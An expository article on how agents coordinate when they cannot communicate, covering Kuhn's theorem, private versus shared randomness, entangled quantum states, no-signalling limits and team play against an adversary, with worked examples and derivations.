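# Coordination under restricted information: what classical agents cannot do and what shared quantum systems add

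## What does it mean to coordinate with restricted information?

Game theory, control theory and quantum information all study coordination under restricted information, in which agents must act as a group although none of them sees everything that affects the group's success. The smallest case has two agents, Alice and Bob, who each choose an action without seeing the other's choice. They may meet beforehand and agree on anything, but they cannot communicate once the task begins. The patterns of joint action they can produce depend on whether they leave the meeting with only a plan, or also with a shared list of random numbers or a pair of quantum particles.

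Agents are in this position when they are too far apart for a message to arrive in time to be useful. *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2014) gives the example of high-frequency trading by a widely dispersed team. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gardiner, Romero and colleagues, 2026) also mentions military applications. Agents who are close together can face the same problem. Brandenburger and La Mura describe two distracted cooks who together need to flip a frittata exactly once, but neither knows whether the other has already flipped it. One flip is worth 4, two flips are worth 1 because the dish is overdone, and no flip is worth 0.

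A single agent who forgets faces formally the same decision problem as a team whose members cannot communicate. An example is a cook who returns to the stove and cannot recall whether he has been there before. Brandenburger and La Mura credit this equivalence to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on teams.

### What the agents see and what they are trying to do

An agent's information variable is whatever it can see when it acts. Khan (2026), in *Quantum Coordination without Conditioning under Restricted Information*, considers a sequence of outcomes $X_1, \dots, X_n$ in which the agent at stage $k$ sees only

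$$Y_k = f_k(X_1, \dots, X_{k-1}),$$

some function of what came before. If $f_k$ passes on the whole history, the agent knows everything that has happened. If $f_k$ is constant, all histories look alike to it.

An outside input is a signal from the environment that reaches one agent during the task and was unknown when the agents prepared whatever they share. For example, a price might appear on Alice's exchange but not on Bob's. Alice's input is $x$ and Bob's is $y$. The notation separates $Y$ from $x$ and $y$ because ignorance of earlier moves and ignorance of a partner's outside input have different remedies.

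The agents' joint behaviour is the probability of each combination of actions given the inputs, $p(a,b|x,y)$. With two possible inputs and two possible actions for each agent, this is a table of sixteen numbers. With no inputs, it is just the four numbers $p(a,b)$.

In a team problem the agents have different information but share one payoff. Ho and Chu, writing in control theory, define a team as an organisation with a single goal or payoff common to all its members. In economics, *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* treats the choice of information variables and of decision rules as the central problem of the theory of teams. If the inputs occur with probability $\pi(x,y)$ and the team earns $u(a,b,x,y)$, the quantity to maximise is

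$$\sum_{x,y} \pi(x,y) \sum_{a,b} p(a,b|x,y)\, u(a,b,x,y).$$

Maximising an expected payoff is one standard of success. Another is to match a target distribution, meaning that the agents must produce a particular $p(a,b|x,y)$ and nothing else will do. The two are easy to run together, and they come apart in the simplest example there is. Khan's target for two agents who each output one bit, with no inputs, is

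$$p(0,1) = p(1,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p(0,0) = p(1,1) = 0.$$

Suppose first that the agents only want to earn a payoff of 1, which they get whenever their bits differ. Alice can always play 0 and Bob can always play 1, which earns the full payoff every time without randomness. This plan fails if they must match the target itself, because the pair (1,0) never occurs. Their bits must then be unpredictable but always differ, and separate coin tosses cannot achieve both.

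Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022), in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*, prove the general result behind the first half of the example. In a team problem where each agent's information comes from the environment and not from the others' moves, neither private coins nor shared random numbers ever beat the best deterministic plan. This is because the expected payoff of a team that uses random numbers is an average over the possible draws, and at least one draw does no worse than that average. The team can fix that draw in advance and drop the randomness. The argument assumes that Alice and Bob can follow different rules. The two cooks must follow the same rule because neither knows who came first, and Brandenburger and La Mura find that independent coin tosses do raise the expected payoff in problems of that kind.

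One reason to care about the distribution is that there may be an adversary. Two guards who must cover different gates can rely on a fixed plan only until an intruder learns it. The information theory paper *Coordination Capacity* (2009) distinguishes two senses of matching a distribution. Empirical coordination requires the frequencies of joint actions to come close to the target, while strong coordination concerns the joint probability distribution itself. Agents who play many rounds and keep count of them can meet Khan's target empirically by alternating (0,1) and (1,0) on a schedule. But an observer would soon predict every move, so agents facing an adversary need strong coordination. From here on, "matching a distribution" means strong coordination.

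A third standard applies when the agents have different payoffs. *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states* (Wang, Scarpa and Winter, 2026) studies players who each maximise their own payoff. The players must be able to produce a joint behaviour, and it must also be an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by departing from it alone.

### Four resources

The weakest resource is private randomness. Each agent tosses its own coins, independent of everyone else's, and the joint behaviour is a product:

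$$p(a,b|x,y) = p_A(a|x)\, p_B(b|y).$$

In a sequential problem, the information variable $Y_k$ replaces the input, and the product has one factor per stage. Harold Kuhn proved that a single agent who remembers everything loses nothing by randomising separately at each stage, so the restriction matters only when information is missing.

Next comes shared randomness. Before the task the agents draw a random number $\lambda$ and each takes a copy. Then

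$$p(a,b|x,y) = \sum_\lambda q(\lambda)\, p_A(a|x,\lambda)\, p_B(b|y,\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a latent variable that accounts for all the correlation between the actions but is hidden from an observer who sees only the actions. Its distribution $q(\lambda)$ must not depend on $x$ or $y$. Otherwise $\lambda$ could carry information about Bob's input to Alice, and the agents would be communicating. Brunner, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2013), in *Bell nonlocality*, a review of the physics, describe two PhD students in distant laboratories who have unlimited computing power, a common strategy and common data from before the experiment, but no telephone. The formula covers everything such students can do.

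With the third resource, entanglement, the agents share a quantum system in a state $\rho$, and each measures its own part in a way that may depend on its input:

$$p(a,b|x,y) = \mathrm{tr}\big[\rho\,(M_{a|x} \otimes N_{b|y})\big].$$

The set of behaviours of this form allows any shared quantum state, entangled or not. The symbols need some explanation, which follows shortly.

The last resource is a limit and not a device. It allows any joint behaviour that obeys no-signalling, the condition that one agent's action probabilities do not depend on the other's input. For Alice this means

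$$\sum_b p(a,b|x,y) = \sum_b p(a,b|x,y') \quad \text{for all } a, x, y, y',$$

and likewise for Bob with the roles exchanged. Deshpande and Kulkarni point out that nobody knows a physical method for realising arbitrary behaviours of this kind. The set is useful as a ceiling, since agents who exceed it must be communicating.

Each of the four sets contains the one before it. The second contains the first because private randomness is the special case of shared randomness in which $\lambda$ has only one possible value. The other two inclusions depend on the quantum rules.

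### The quantum mechanics needed

A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, written $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. It can also be in a superposition $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are complex numbers with $|\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1$. By the Born rule, measuring the qubit in the standard basis gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$.

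So far a qubit looks like an elaborate coin. The difference lies in the choice of measurement, which Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, illustrates with the two states

$$|+\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\big), \qquad |-\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle - |1\rangle\big).$$

Measuring $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$ in the standard basis gives 0 and 1 with probability one half each, so that measurement cannot tell the two states apart. The Hadamard operation turns $|+\rangle$ into $|0\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ into $|1\rangle$, so applying it before measuring identifies the original state with certainty. The two steps together amount to a measurement in a different basis, made up of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$. An agent who holds a qubit can therefore choose which basis to use based on its input.

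Physicists use a density matrix $\rho$ to describe a system that is in one of several states with given probabilities. A general measurement is a list of matrices $M_j$, one per outcome, that are positive semidefinite (which keeps probabilities from being negative) and add up to the identity matrix. The Born rule gives the probability of outcome $j$ as $\mathrm{tr}(\rho M_j)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The tensor product $\otimes$ combines the matrices for two systems into a matrix for the pair, and this gives the formula for the third resource.

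A shared state is separable if it has the form

$$\rho = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \rho_i \otimes \rho'_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

that is, if it is a probabilistic mixture of states in which each agent's part has a state of its own. Any other state is entangled. Compare two cases. In the first, a source tosses a coin and sends both agents $|0\rangle$ or both agents $|1\rangle$, which makes a separable state. In the second, the pair is in the Bell state $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)$, which is entangled. If both agents measure in the standard basis, the two cases look identical: the outcomes are random and always agree. If both measure in the $|+\rangle, |-\rangle$ basis, the Bell state still gives perfect agreement, while the separable state gives agreement only half the time.

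This shows that the states differ, but not yet that entanglement beats shared randomness. Agents with two shared random bits, one for each basis, can imitate the Bell state in both of these measurements. Each agent outputs the first bit if its input calls for the standard basis and the second bit otherwise. Their outputs agree when the inputs match and are independent when the inputs differ, just as with the Bell state. The imitation fails only when the agents also use bases at intermediate angles, as they do in the CHSH game, the standard test case for entangled coordination.

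Does Bob's measurement send anything to Alice? To find her probabilities, add up the joint probabilities over Bob's outcomes. His matrices $N_{b|y}$ sum to the identity whatever $y$ is, so

$$\sum_b \mathrm{tr}\big[\rho\,(M_{a|x} \otimes N_{b|y})\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big[\rho\,(M_{a|x} \otimes I)\big],$$

and $y$ has dropped out. With the Bell state, Alice sees 0 half the time and 1 half the time whichever basis Bob picks, and even if he measures nothing. The correlation becomes visible only when the two compare their records. Deshpande and Kulkarni add that the order of the measurements makes no difference to the joint probabilities. Gardiner and colleagues call the popular idea of faster-than-light communication through entanglement a misconception, and the calculation bears them out.

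By the same calculation, every quantum behaviour is no-signalling. Every shared-randomness behaviour is also quantum, because the agents can store $\lambda$ in a separable state and read it off by measurement. Gardiner and colleagues state that all the inclusions are strict in general. However, the inclusions of shared randomness in quantum and of quantum in no-signalling can be strict only if each agent has at least two possible inputs and at least two possible outcomes. Otherwise, as Brunner and colleagues note, no behaviour goes beyond shared randomness. With no inputs, for example, the agents can draw the pair $(a,b)$ from the target distribution in advance and each take one half, so shared randomness, entanglement and no-signalling all allow the same behaviours.

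Replacing private randomness with shared randomness can be enough for agents who must match a distribution, as it is for Khan's two bits. It does not raise the best expected payoff of a team whose members can follow different rules. Entanglement can still raise that payoff, because some quantum behaviours are not averages of deterministic plans and the argument for dropping the randomness does not apply to them.

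### Two meanings of "classical local model"

The vocabulary for these sets varies from field to field:

| Resource | Gardiner and colleagues | Deshpande and Kulkarni | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private randomness | factorized policies | behavioural strategies | product behaviours |
| Shared randomness | shared randomness policies | classical strategies | local behaviours |
| Shared quantum state | shared entanglement policies | quantum strategies | quantum behaviours |
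| No-signalling | non-signaling policies | no-signalling strategies | belief-invariant behaviours |

Most of these differences are harmless, but the word "local" can cause confusion. Khan uses "local classical model" to mean the product formula, in which agents have only private randomness. Physicists who call a behaviour local mean the formula with $\lambda$, in which classical agents also share random numbers. Khan finds that separable states produce distributions that no classical local rules can produce, while Wang and colleagues hold that behaviours from separable states are always local. Both statements are true because Khan compares separable states with agents who have only private randomness, and Wang and colleagues compare them with agents who also have shared random numbers.

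A claim to have beaten "the classical limit" can therefore mean little or a great deal, depending on whether the classical agents had private or shared randomness. Naming that resource is safer than using the phrase "classical local model". The term "quantum advantage" is best kept for the harder comparison, in which the highest expected score with entanglement exceeds the highest expected score with shared randomness.

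## Why can agents who cannot see the past not produce some joint behaviours?

A player who moves several times in a game can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player randomly picks a complete plan before the game starts, covering what to do in every situation it might face. With a behavioural strategy, it makes an independent random choice at each decision point. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes a mixed strategy as using one random seed, chosen at the start, and a behavioural strategy as using a new seed for every decision.

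A single random seed can link choices made at different times. Suppose a player must output two bits in turn and aims for Khan's target of 01 half the time and 10 half the time. With a mixed strategy, the player tosses a fair coin once to choose between the plans "0, then 1" and "1, then 0". With a behavioural strategy, the player tosses one coin for the first bit and a fresh coin for the second. The second toss can depend on the first bit only if the player still knows it.

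### Kuhn's theorem

In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that every mixed strategy of a player has an equivalent behavioural strategy if and only if the player has perfect recall. Two strategies are equivalent if they lead to each point in the game with the same probability, whatever the other players do. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) quotes Kuhn's explanation that perfect recall means the rules allow the player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices".

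Foo and Schipper point out that most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient for behavioural strategies to match every mixed strategy. Kuhn also proved that it is necessary, and *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) extends this result to a wider class of games that includes his. Necessity is the part that matters for agents with restricted information, because it means that a player with imperfect recall always has at least one mixed strategy that no behavioural strategy can match.

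The sufficiency half comes with a recipe. An information set $I$ is a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart, so it corresponds to one value of the information variable $Y$. Let $\sigma(s)$ be the probability that the mixed strategy draws plan $s$. Let $S(I)$ be the set of plans that leave $I$ reachable, and $S(I,a)$ the set of those that also choose action $a$ there. The behavioural strategy then plays $a$ at $I$ with probability

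$$\beta(a|I) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S(I,a)} \sigma(s)}{\sum_{s \in S(I)} \sigma(s)}.$$

In words, the player considers only the plans it could still be following at $I$, and randomises over actions in proportion to the total probability of the plans that prescribe each one. If the denominator is zero, the player never reaches $I$, so any choice will do.

For the two bits, both plans are open at the start, so a player following the recipe outputs 0 or 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ each. If it remembers having played 0, the only plan it could be following is "0, then 1", so it plays 1 with probability 1. Likewise, after a 1 it plays 0 with probability 1. The pairs 01 and 10 therefore each occur with probability $\tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac12$, as required.

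Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has an example in which the conditioning does more work. Player 1 chooses $a$ or $b$, and Player 2 then chooses $c$ or $d$. Only if the choices were $b$ and $d$ does Player 1 move again, choosing $e$ or $f$. Player 1's mixed strategy puts these probabilities on its four plans:

$$(a,e): \tfrac{1}{12}, \quad (a,f): \tfrac{4}{12}, \quad (b,e): \tfrac{2}{12}, \quad (b,f): \tfrac{5}{12}.$$

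At the first move, Player 1 should play $b$ with probability $\tfrac{2}{12} + \tfrac{5}{12} = \tfrac{7}{12}$. At the second move, only the plans that begin with $b$ are still possible, so it should play $e$ with probability $\tfrac{2}{12} \div \tfrac{7}{12} = \tfrac27$. Multiplying the two gives $\tfrac{7}{12} \times \tfrac27 = \tfrac{2}{12}$, the probability of the plan $(b,e)$. Using the overall probability of $e$ across all four plans, $\tfrac{3}{12}$, would give $\tfrac{7}{48}$ instead of $\tfrac{8}{48}$, because that figure includes the plan $(a,e)$, whose second half Player 1 never carries out.

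The same cancellation happens in longer games. A plan leaves a player's next information set reachable exactly when it left the previous one reachable and chose the action there that leads to the next. Each denominator therefore cancels against the numerator before it, leaving the total probability of the plans that fit the whole path. This cancellation needs perfect recall. Foo and Schipper prove that, for a player who remembers its own experience, a plan that allows one situation in an information set to occur allows all of them. Brandenburger and La Mura define perfect recall by this property.

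### What a blind second move rules out

Now suppose the player forgets its first bit. It then has a single information set at the second move, which both plans reach, one after playing 0 and the other after playing 1. The recipe still applies, but it gives a fair coin flip at that move, so each of the four pairs occurs a quarter of the time.

No other behavioural strategy does the job either. Let $a$ be the probability that the first bit is 0 and $b$ the probability that the second bit is 0. Because the second toss cannot depend on the first bit, the joint distribution is a product:

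$$p(0,0) = ab, \quad p(0,1) = a(1-b), \quad p(1,0) = (1-a)b, \quad p(1,1) = (1-a)(1-b).$$

The target requires $ab = 0$, so $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. If $a = 0$, the first bit is always 1 and the pair 01 never occurs. If $b = 0$, the second bit is always 1 and the pair 10 never occurs. The target includes both pairs, so the agents cannot produce it. Bonanno's textbook makes the same argument about a one-player game in which the two choices must match rather than differ.

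Forgetting does no harm in one of Bonanno's games but does in the other, and counting free probabilities shows why. A mixed strategy over four plans has three free probabilities, while a behavioural strategy with two binary choices has only two. In the game with moves $a$, $b$, $e$ and $f$, two are enough, because Player 1's choices can unfold in only three ways ($a$ alone, $b$ then $e$, or $b$ then $f$). For a player who outputs two bits there are four ways, and specifying their probabilities takes three numbers. A player who remembers the first bit has three, because it can set the probability for the second bit separately after a 0 and after a 1, but a player who forgets the first bit has only two.

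Agents may also see only part of the past. By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution is a product of factors $P(x_k|x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$, one for each stage. Agents with private randomness can supply only factors of the form $P_k(x_k|y_k)$, where $y_k$ is what agent $k$ sees. They can therefore match a target distribution if and only if, whenever two histories that occur under the target look the same to an agent, the target assigns the same probabilities to that agent's next action after both. Suppose a third agent sees how many 1s the first two agents played but not who played them. It can play 1 whenever the first two agree, because they agree when the count is 0 or 2. It cannot reliably copy the first agent if 01 and 10 both occur, because the count is 1 in both cases but the first agent's action differs.

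### How close can private coins get?

Agents can sometimes closely approximate a joint behaviour they cannot produce exactly, so it matters how far the target is from the closest behaviour they can produce. A standard measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no possible outcomes in common.

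Let Alice produce the first bit and Bob the second. Alice plays 0 with probability $a$ and Bob plays 1 with probability $c = 1 - b$. Write $u = ac$ for the probability of 01 and $v = (1-a)(1-c)$ for the probability of 10. Since the target gives no weight to 00 or 11, the distance is the total shortfall on the two pairs that it does want:

$$d = \max\!\big(0, \tfrac12 - u\big) + \max\!\big(0, \tfrac12 - v\big).$$

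Alice and Bob would like both $u$ and $v$ to be large, but the two compete. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so

$$\sqrt{u} + \sqrt{v} \;\le\; \frac{a+c}{2} + \frac{(1-a)+(1-c)}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

Put $s = \sqrt{u}$. Then $v$ is at most $(1-s)^2$, and the agents reach that maximum, with $u$ unchanged, by setting $a = c = s$. A larger $v$ never increases $d$, so the best plan has this form. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 turns $s$ into $1-s$, so it is enough to look at $s \ge \tfrac12$:

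- For $s$ between $\tfrac12$ and $1/\sqrt2$, both pairs fall short, and $d = 1 - s^2 - (1-s)^2 = 2s(1-s)$, which decreases as $s$ grows.
- For $s$ above $1/\sqrt2$, only 10 falls short, and $d = \tfrac12 - (1-s)^2$, which increases with $s$.

The minimum is at $s = 1/\sqrt2$, where

$$d = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big) = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414.$$

So the agents get closest when Alice plays 0 with probability about 0.707 and Bob plays 1 with the same probability. The table compares this plan with two more obvious ones.

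| Plan | 01 | 10 | Bits equal | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice always plays 0, Bob always plays 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both toss fair coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice plays 0 and Bob plays 1, each with probability $1/\sqrt2$ | 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.414 | 0.414 |

This is a poor approximation. It improves only slightly on the obvious plans, and the bits come out equal in about two rounds out of five, which never happens under the target. If the agents repeat the plan independently, they have about a 7% chance of getting through five rounds without equal bits.

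Two agents with private coins can make their bits differ every time only by fixing their roles. If they play 1 with probabilities $a$ and $b$, their bits match with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, which is zero only when one agent always plays 0 and the other always plays 1. Fixed roles are predictable, and if playing 1 means doing an unpleasant job, the same agent always does it. Fair coins give each agent the job half the time, but half the time both agents do it or neither does.

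### Why a team is like one forgetful player

The proof is the same whether the two bits come from one player who forgets or from two agents who cannot see each other. This is an instance of Marschak and Radner's equivalence between teams and forgetful players.

We can treat a team as a single player who makes every member's decisions. If Bob cannot see Alice's move, then this player, when acting for Bob, has forgotten the move it made for Alice, along with any private information she had. Combining the members works because a team has a single payoff and, by Radner's (2018) definition in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, common beliefs, so the player needs only one set of probabilities. Agents with conflicting interests could not be combined in this way.

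Conversely, a forgetful player can be treated as several agents, one for each information set, who all receive the player's payoff. Each agent knows only what the player would know at that point. This works as long as the player never passes through the same information set twice in one play of the game. The absent-minded driver can do so, because he cannot tell his first decision from his second, so his case needs separate treatment.

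Game theorists routinely treat a team as a single player. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) does this for Alice and Bob, who independently choose sides of their coins. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) does it for two players who collude in three-player poker. An imaginary coordinator plays both hands but cannot use what it knows about one hand while playing the other. The 2026 paper uses a number $k$ to measure how unequal the members' information is. When $k = 1$, all members know the same things and the coordinator has perfect recall, so Kuhn's theorem applies to the team as a whole.

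The combined player can forget a move or a piece of information, and the consequences differ. The two-bit target involves only a forgotten move. Brandenburger and La Mura give an example in which information is lost as well. Nature goes left with probability $\tfrac13$ and right with probability $\tfrac23$. After left, Ann can end the game with a payoff of 1 or pass the decision to Bob. After right, the decision goes directly to Bob. Bob earns the team 2 by choosing Left if Ann passed to him or Right if Nature went right, and nothing otherwise, but he cannot tell which happened.

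The team's best plan is for Ann to end the game and for Bob to choose Right, which gives an expected payoff of $\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times 2 = \tfrac53$. A single player who remembers its moves would pass after left, recall having passed, and earn 2 every time. A single player who reached the last decision unable to recall whether it had already moved would do no better than the team. Memory adds $\tfrac13$ to the expected payoff here because it provides information about Nature's move, which a coin toss does not.

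Forgotten moves are easier to deal with if the team can agree on a plan beforehand. If Bob knows Alice's plan and what she knew when she moved, he can work out her move without seeing it. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022), which studies teams that coordinate their plans before play, therefore treats teammates' hidden actions as if they were observed. Private information is the harder obstacle in that setting. In the two-bit problem, Bob cannot work out Alice's move because it depends on a coin that only she has seen.

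The equivalence lets us apply Kuhn's terms to teams. A behavioural strategy of the combined player corresponds to team members tossing private coins, and a mixed strategy corresponds to the team drawing one complete joint plan at random. The equivalence does not make either problem easy to solve. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives hardness results for computing good strategies for forgetful players, and these hold even in games with no chance moves.

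Foo and Schipper give an example of a mixed strategy that a forgetful player cannot carry out. The player must choose at random between "play left after having played left" and "play right after having played right", but by the second move it no longer knows which way it went. The example depends on the player also forgetting the result of the random draw. A player who wrote the result on a slip of paper and looked at it before each decision could follow the plan without remembering its earlier moves. Alice and Bob can do the same if each takes a copy of the slip before they separate.

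## How much does shared randomness repair?

Agents that receive no outside inputs can use shared randomness to produce any joint distribution of actions. They must be able to draw random numbers together beforehand and each keep a record of them, but it does not matter how little they see of one another's moves or what else they forget.

### Drawing the actions in advance

Let $P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the target distribution. Before the task, the agents draw one complete sequence $\lambda = (\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n)$ from $P$, and agent $k$ takes the entry $\lambda_k$. When its turn comes, agent $k$ plays $\lambda_k$ and ignores everything it sees. The probability of any particular sequence of actions is then

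$$\sum_{\lambda} P(\lambda) \prod_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_k = \lambda_k] = P(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only the term with $\lambda = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$ survives, so the agents match the target exactly.

The proof does not use the information variables $Y_k$, so it also covers distributions that only a player with perfect recall could generate step by step. Such a player chooses each action with probability $P(x_k|x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$, which depends on the whole history. The agents can run the same procedure before play begins, when nothing is hidden from anyone, and record the results. For Khan's target, they toss a single coin to decide which agent gets 0 and which gets 1. If an agent must copy the first player's bit but will see only how many 1s came before, it can record that bit in advance.

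*Coordination Capacity* states the result for three isolated agents and works out how much shared randomness they need. Drawing whole sequences often uses more shared bits than necessary, because private coins can supply some of the randomness. Suppose three agents must each take a different task, at random, from a list of 3,000. Writing down a complete assignment takes about 35 bits per round. Over many rounds, about 4.75 shared bits per round are enough to come as close to the target as the agents like. That figure hardly changes for longer lists, because the shared bits only have to give each agent its own third of the list, from which it picks privately.

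In general, the agents need a shared variable $U$ that makes their actions independent once $U$ is known. The required rate is the smallest possible value of $I(X,Y,Z;U)$, the number of bits of information that $U$ carries about the three actions. In Khan's target, the two bits always differ, so neither agent can choose privately and the agents use a full shared bit per round.

### Where a prepared plan stops working

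Now suppose the environment gives Alice a random bit during the task, and Bob must play the opposite. Bob succeeds half the time, whatever random numbers they share, because they drew those numbers before Alice's bit existed. An entangled pair would not help either, because to do better, Bob's action would have to depend on Alice's input, which would violate no-signalling.

Only a message can fix this, but shared randomness can make the message much shorter. In another example from *Coordination Capacity*, Alice gets one of $k$ tasks at random, and Bob must choose at random among the others. With 100 tasks and no shared randomness, Alice has to send Bob nearly 2 bits per round. If they share at least $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ random bits per round, she needs to send only $\log_2(100/99)$, or about 0.015 bits. She can send so little because a task Bob picked at random without any message would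 already differ from hers 99 times in 100.

Without messages, agents with outside inputs can still prepare an answer to each input they might receive. Alice can even toss her private coins in advance, once for each possible input, and write the results next to the shared number. Her action then becomes a fixed function $f$ of her input, and Bob's becomes a fixed function $g$ of his. If $w(f,g)$ is the probability that the preparation produces this pair of functions, the joint behaviour is

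$$p(a,b|x,y) = \sum_{f,g} w(f,g)\, \mathbf{1}[a = f(x)]\, \mathbf{1}[b = g(y)].$$

Shared randomness lets agents mix deterministic plans. With binary inputs and actions, each agent has four possible functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, or flip it. Two agents therefore have sixteen joint plans, and shared randomness produces exactly the weighted averages of the sixteen corresponding tables. Deshpande and Kulkarni call this set the local polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the deterministic plans.

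A plan fixes an answer to every possible input, including those that never arrive, and these answers constrain one another. If Alice's two answers are $a_0, a_1$ and Bob's are $b_0, b_1$, then $a_0 = b_0$, $a_0 = b_1$ and $a_1 = b_0$ together imply $a_1 = b_1$. So no mixture of plans can make the agents always agree on three of the four input pairs and always differ on the fourth. Yet that behaviour involves no communication if each agent's bit, taken alone, is a fair coin toss. Deshpande and Kulkarni credit Anantharam and Borkar with showing that shared randomness cannot produce every behaviour that a ban on communication allows. Entanglement can produce some of these missing behaviours, but it cannot help Bob guess Alice's random bit.

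### Why fixed odds make randomness useless to a team

Shared randomness lets a team produce more joint behaviours, but it does not necessarily raise the team's payoff. Deshpande and Kulkarni prove that it never does when no agent's moves affect what the others see. Brandenburger and La Mura prove a version that also covers teams whose members' moves affect what their teammates later see. Their result applies to Kuhn trees, which are decision problems where no path from start to finish passes through the same information set twice.

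Let a joint plan $m$ specify one move at every information set, and let $\pi(m)$ be its expected payoff, averaged over nature's moves. Now give the team signals, such as coin tosses, and let each member choose its move according to the signal it sees. The signals must be classical, meaning that a single joint probability distribution covers all of them, including those at information sets the team never reaches. Each combination of signals then selects one joint plan. If $w(m)$ is the probability that the signals select $m$, the expected payoff is

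$$\sum_m w(m)\,\pi(m) \;\le\; \max_m \pi(m).$$

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the team may as well play the best plan every time.

Ann and Bob's game shows the bound at work. Bob cannot tell whether Ann passed the decision to him or nature sent it to him directly. The four joint plans have these expected payoffs:

| | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ends the game | 1/3 | 5/3 |
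| Ann passes | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Any coins they consult, shared or private, give a weighted average of these four numbers, so the team cannot get more than 5/3.

Deshpande and Kulkarni's theorem assumes finitely many observations and actions. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) proves the same result for continuous ones. It also proves that private randomness does not help any team whose members act in a fixed order, even if one member's action changes what another observes.

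These results require the signals to be independent of nature, and Brandenburger and La Mura give an example in which they are not. Nature goes left or right with equal probability, and a player must choose the same direction without seeing nature's choice. Without a signal, the player succeeds half the time. With a coin that lands heads exactly when nature goes left, the player succeeds every time. The gain comes from the coin's information about nature, which a sensor could provide equally well.

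Signals can also leak information about the team's own moves. In Ann and Bob's game, suppose Bob's coin lands heads if Ann has tossed hers and tails if she has not. Ann tosses her coin only if nature goes left, and then always passes. Bob can tell the two situations apart, and the team earns 2 every time. To rule this out, Brandenburger and La Mura require the probabilities for any one coin, or any group of coins, to be the same whichever other coins the players toss. This condition is the decision-tree counterpart of no-signalling. Anyone claiming that a shared device improves a team's payoff should therefore check that the device carries no information about nature or earlier moves.

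The restriction to Kuhn trees matters because a joint plan lists only one move per information set. The two distracted cooks pass through the same information set twice, so separate coins can produce different moves on the two visits, which no deterministic plan can do. The proof also assumes that nature's odds are fixed, which fails when an opponent chooses its move after studying the team's strategy.

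### Playing against an opponent

Alice and Bob each choose a bit, and an opponent tries to guess what they chose. Alice and Bob win if their bits match and the guess is wrong. The opponent knows their strategy, including the odds of any coin flips, but not the outcomes.

A fixed plan always loses. If both teammates always play 0, the opponent guesses 0. Suppose instead that they toss private coins, and that Alice plays 0 with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$. The team wins with probability $pq$ if the opponent guesses 1 and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if it guesses 0. Multiplying the two gives

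$$pq \times (1-p)(1-q) = p(1-p) \times q(1-q) \le \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16},$$

so the smaller of the two is at most $\tfrac14$. Fair coins achieve that figure.

If the teammates share one fair coin, both can play whatever it shows. Their bits then always agree and the opponent is wrong half the time, so they win with probability $\tfrac12$. No strategy can guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses at random will be right about any common bit half the time. The same limit applies to an entangled pair, which would double the team's chances compared with private coins, just as an ordinary shared coin does.

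The averaging argument still holds for each guess separately, but it fails for the smaller of the two averages, which is what the team now cares about. "Both play 0" always wins against a guess of 1 and always loses against a guess of 0, while "both play 1" does the opposite. Each plan alone guarantees a winning probability of 0, but an equal mixture guarantees $\tfrac12$. Private coins cannot produce this mixture, since fair coins also give unequal bits half the time.

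Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, uses a relabelled version of this game to show that with private coins, it also matters which side commits to its strategy first. The table gives the team's best probability of winning when the opponent can respond to the team's strategy and when the team can respond to the opponent's.

| Team's resource | Team commits first | Opponent commits first |
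|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 0 | 1/2 |
| Private coins | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shared coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, when two individual players with opposed interests can both randomise, it doesn't matter which commits to a strategy first. The theorem also applies to a team with a shared coin, because the team can randomise over joint plans as one player would. If the team has only private coins, it can't do this, and committing first halves its chance of winning in this game.

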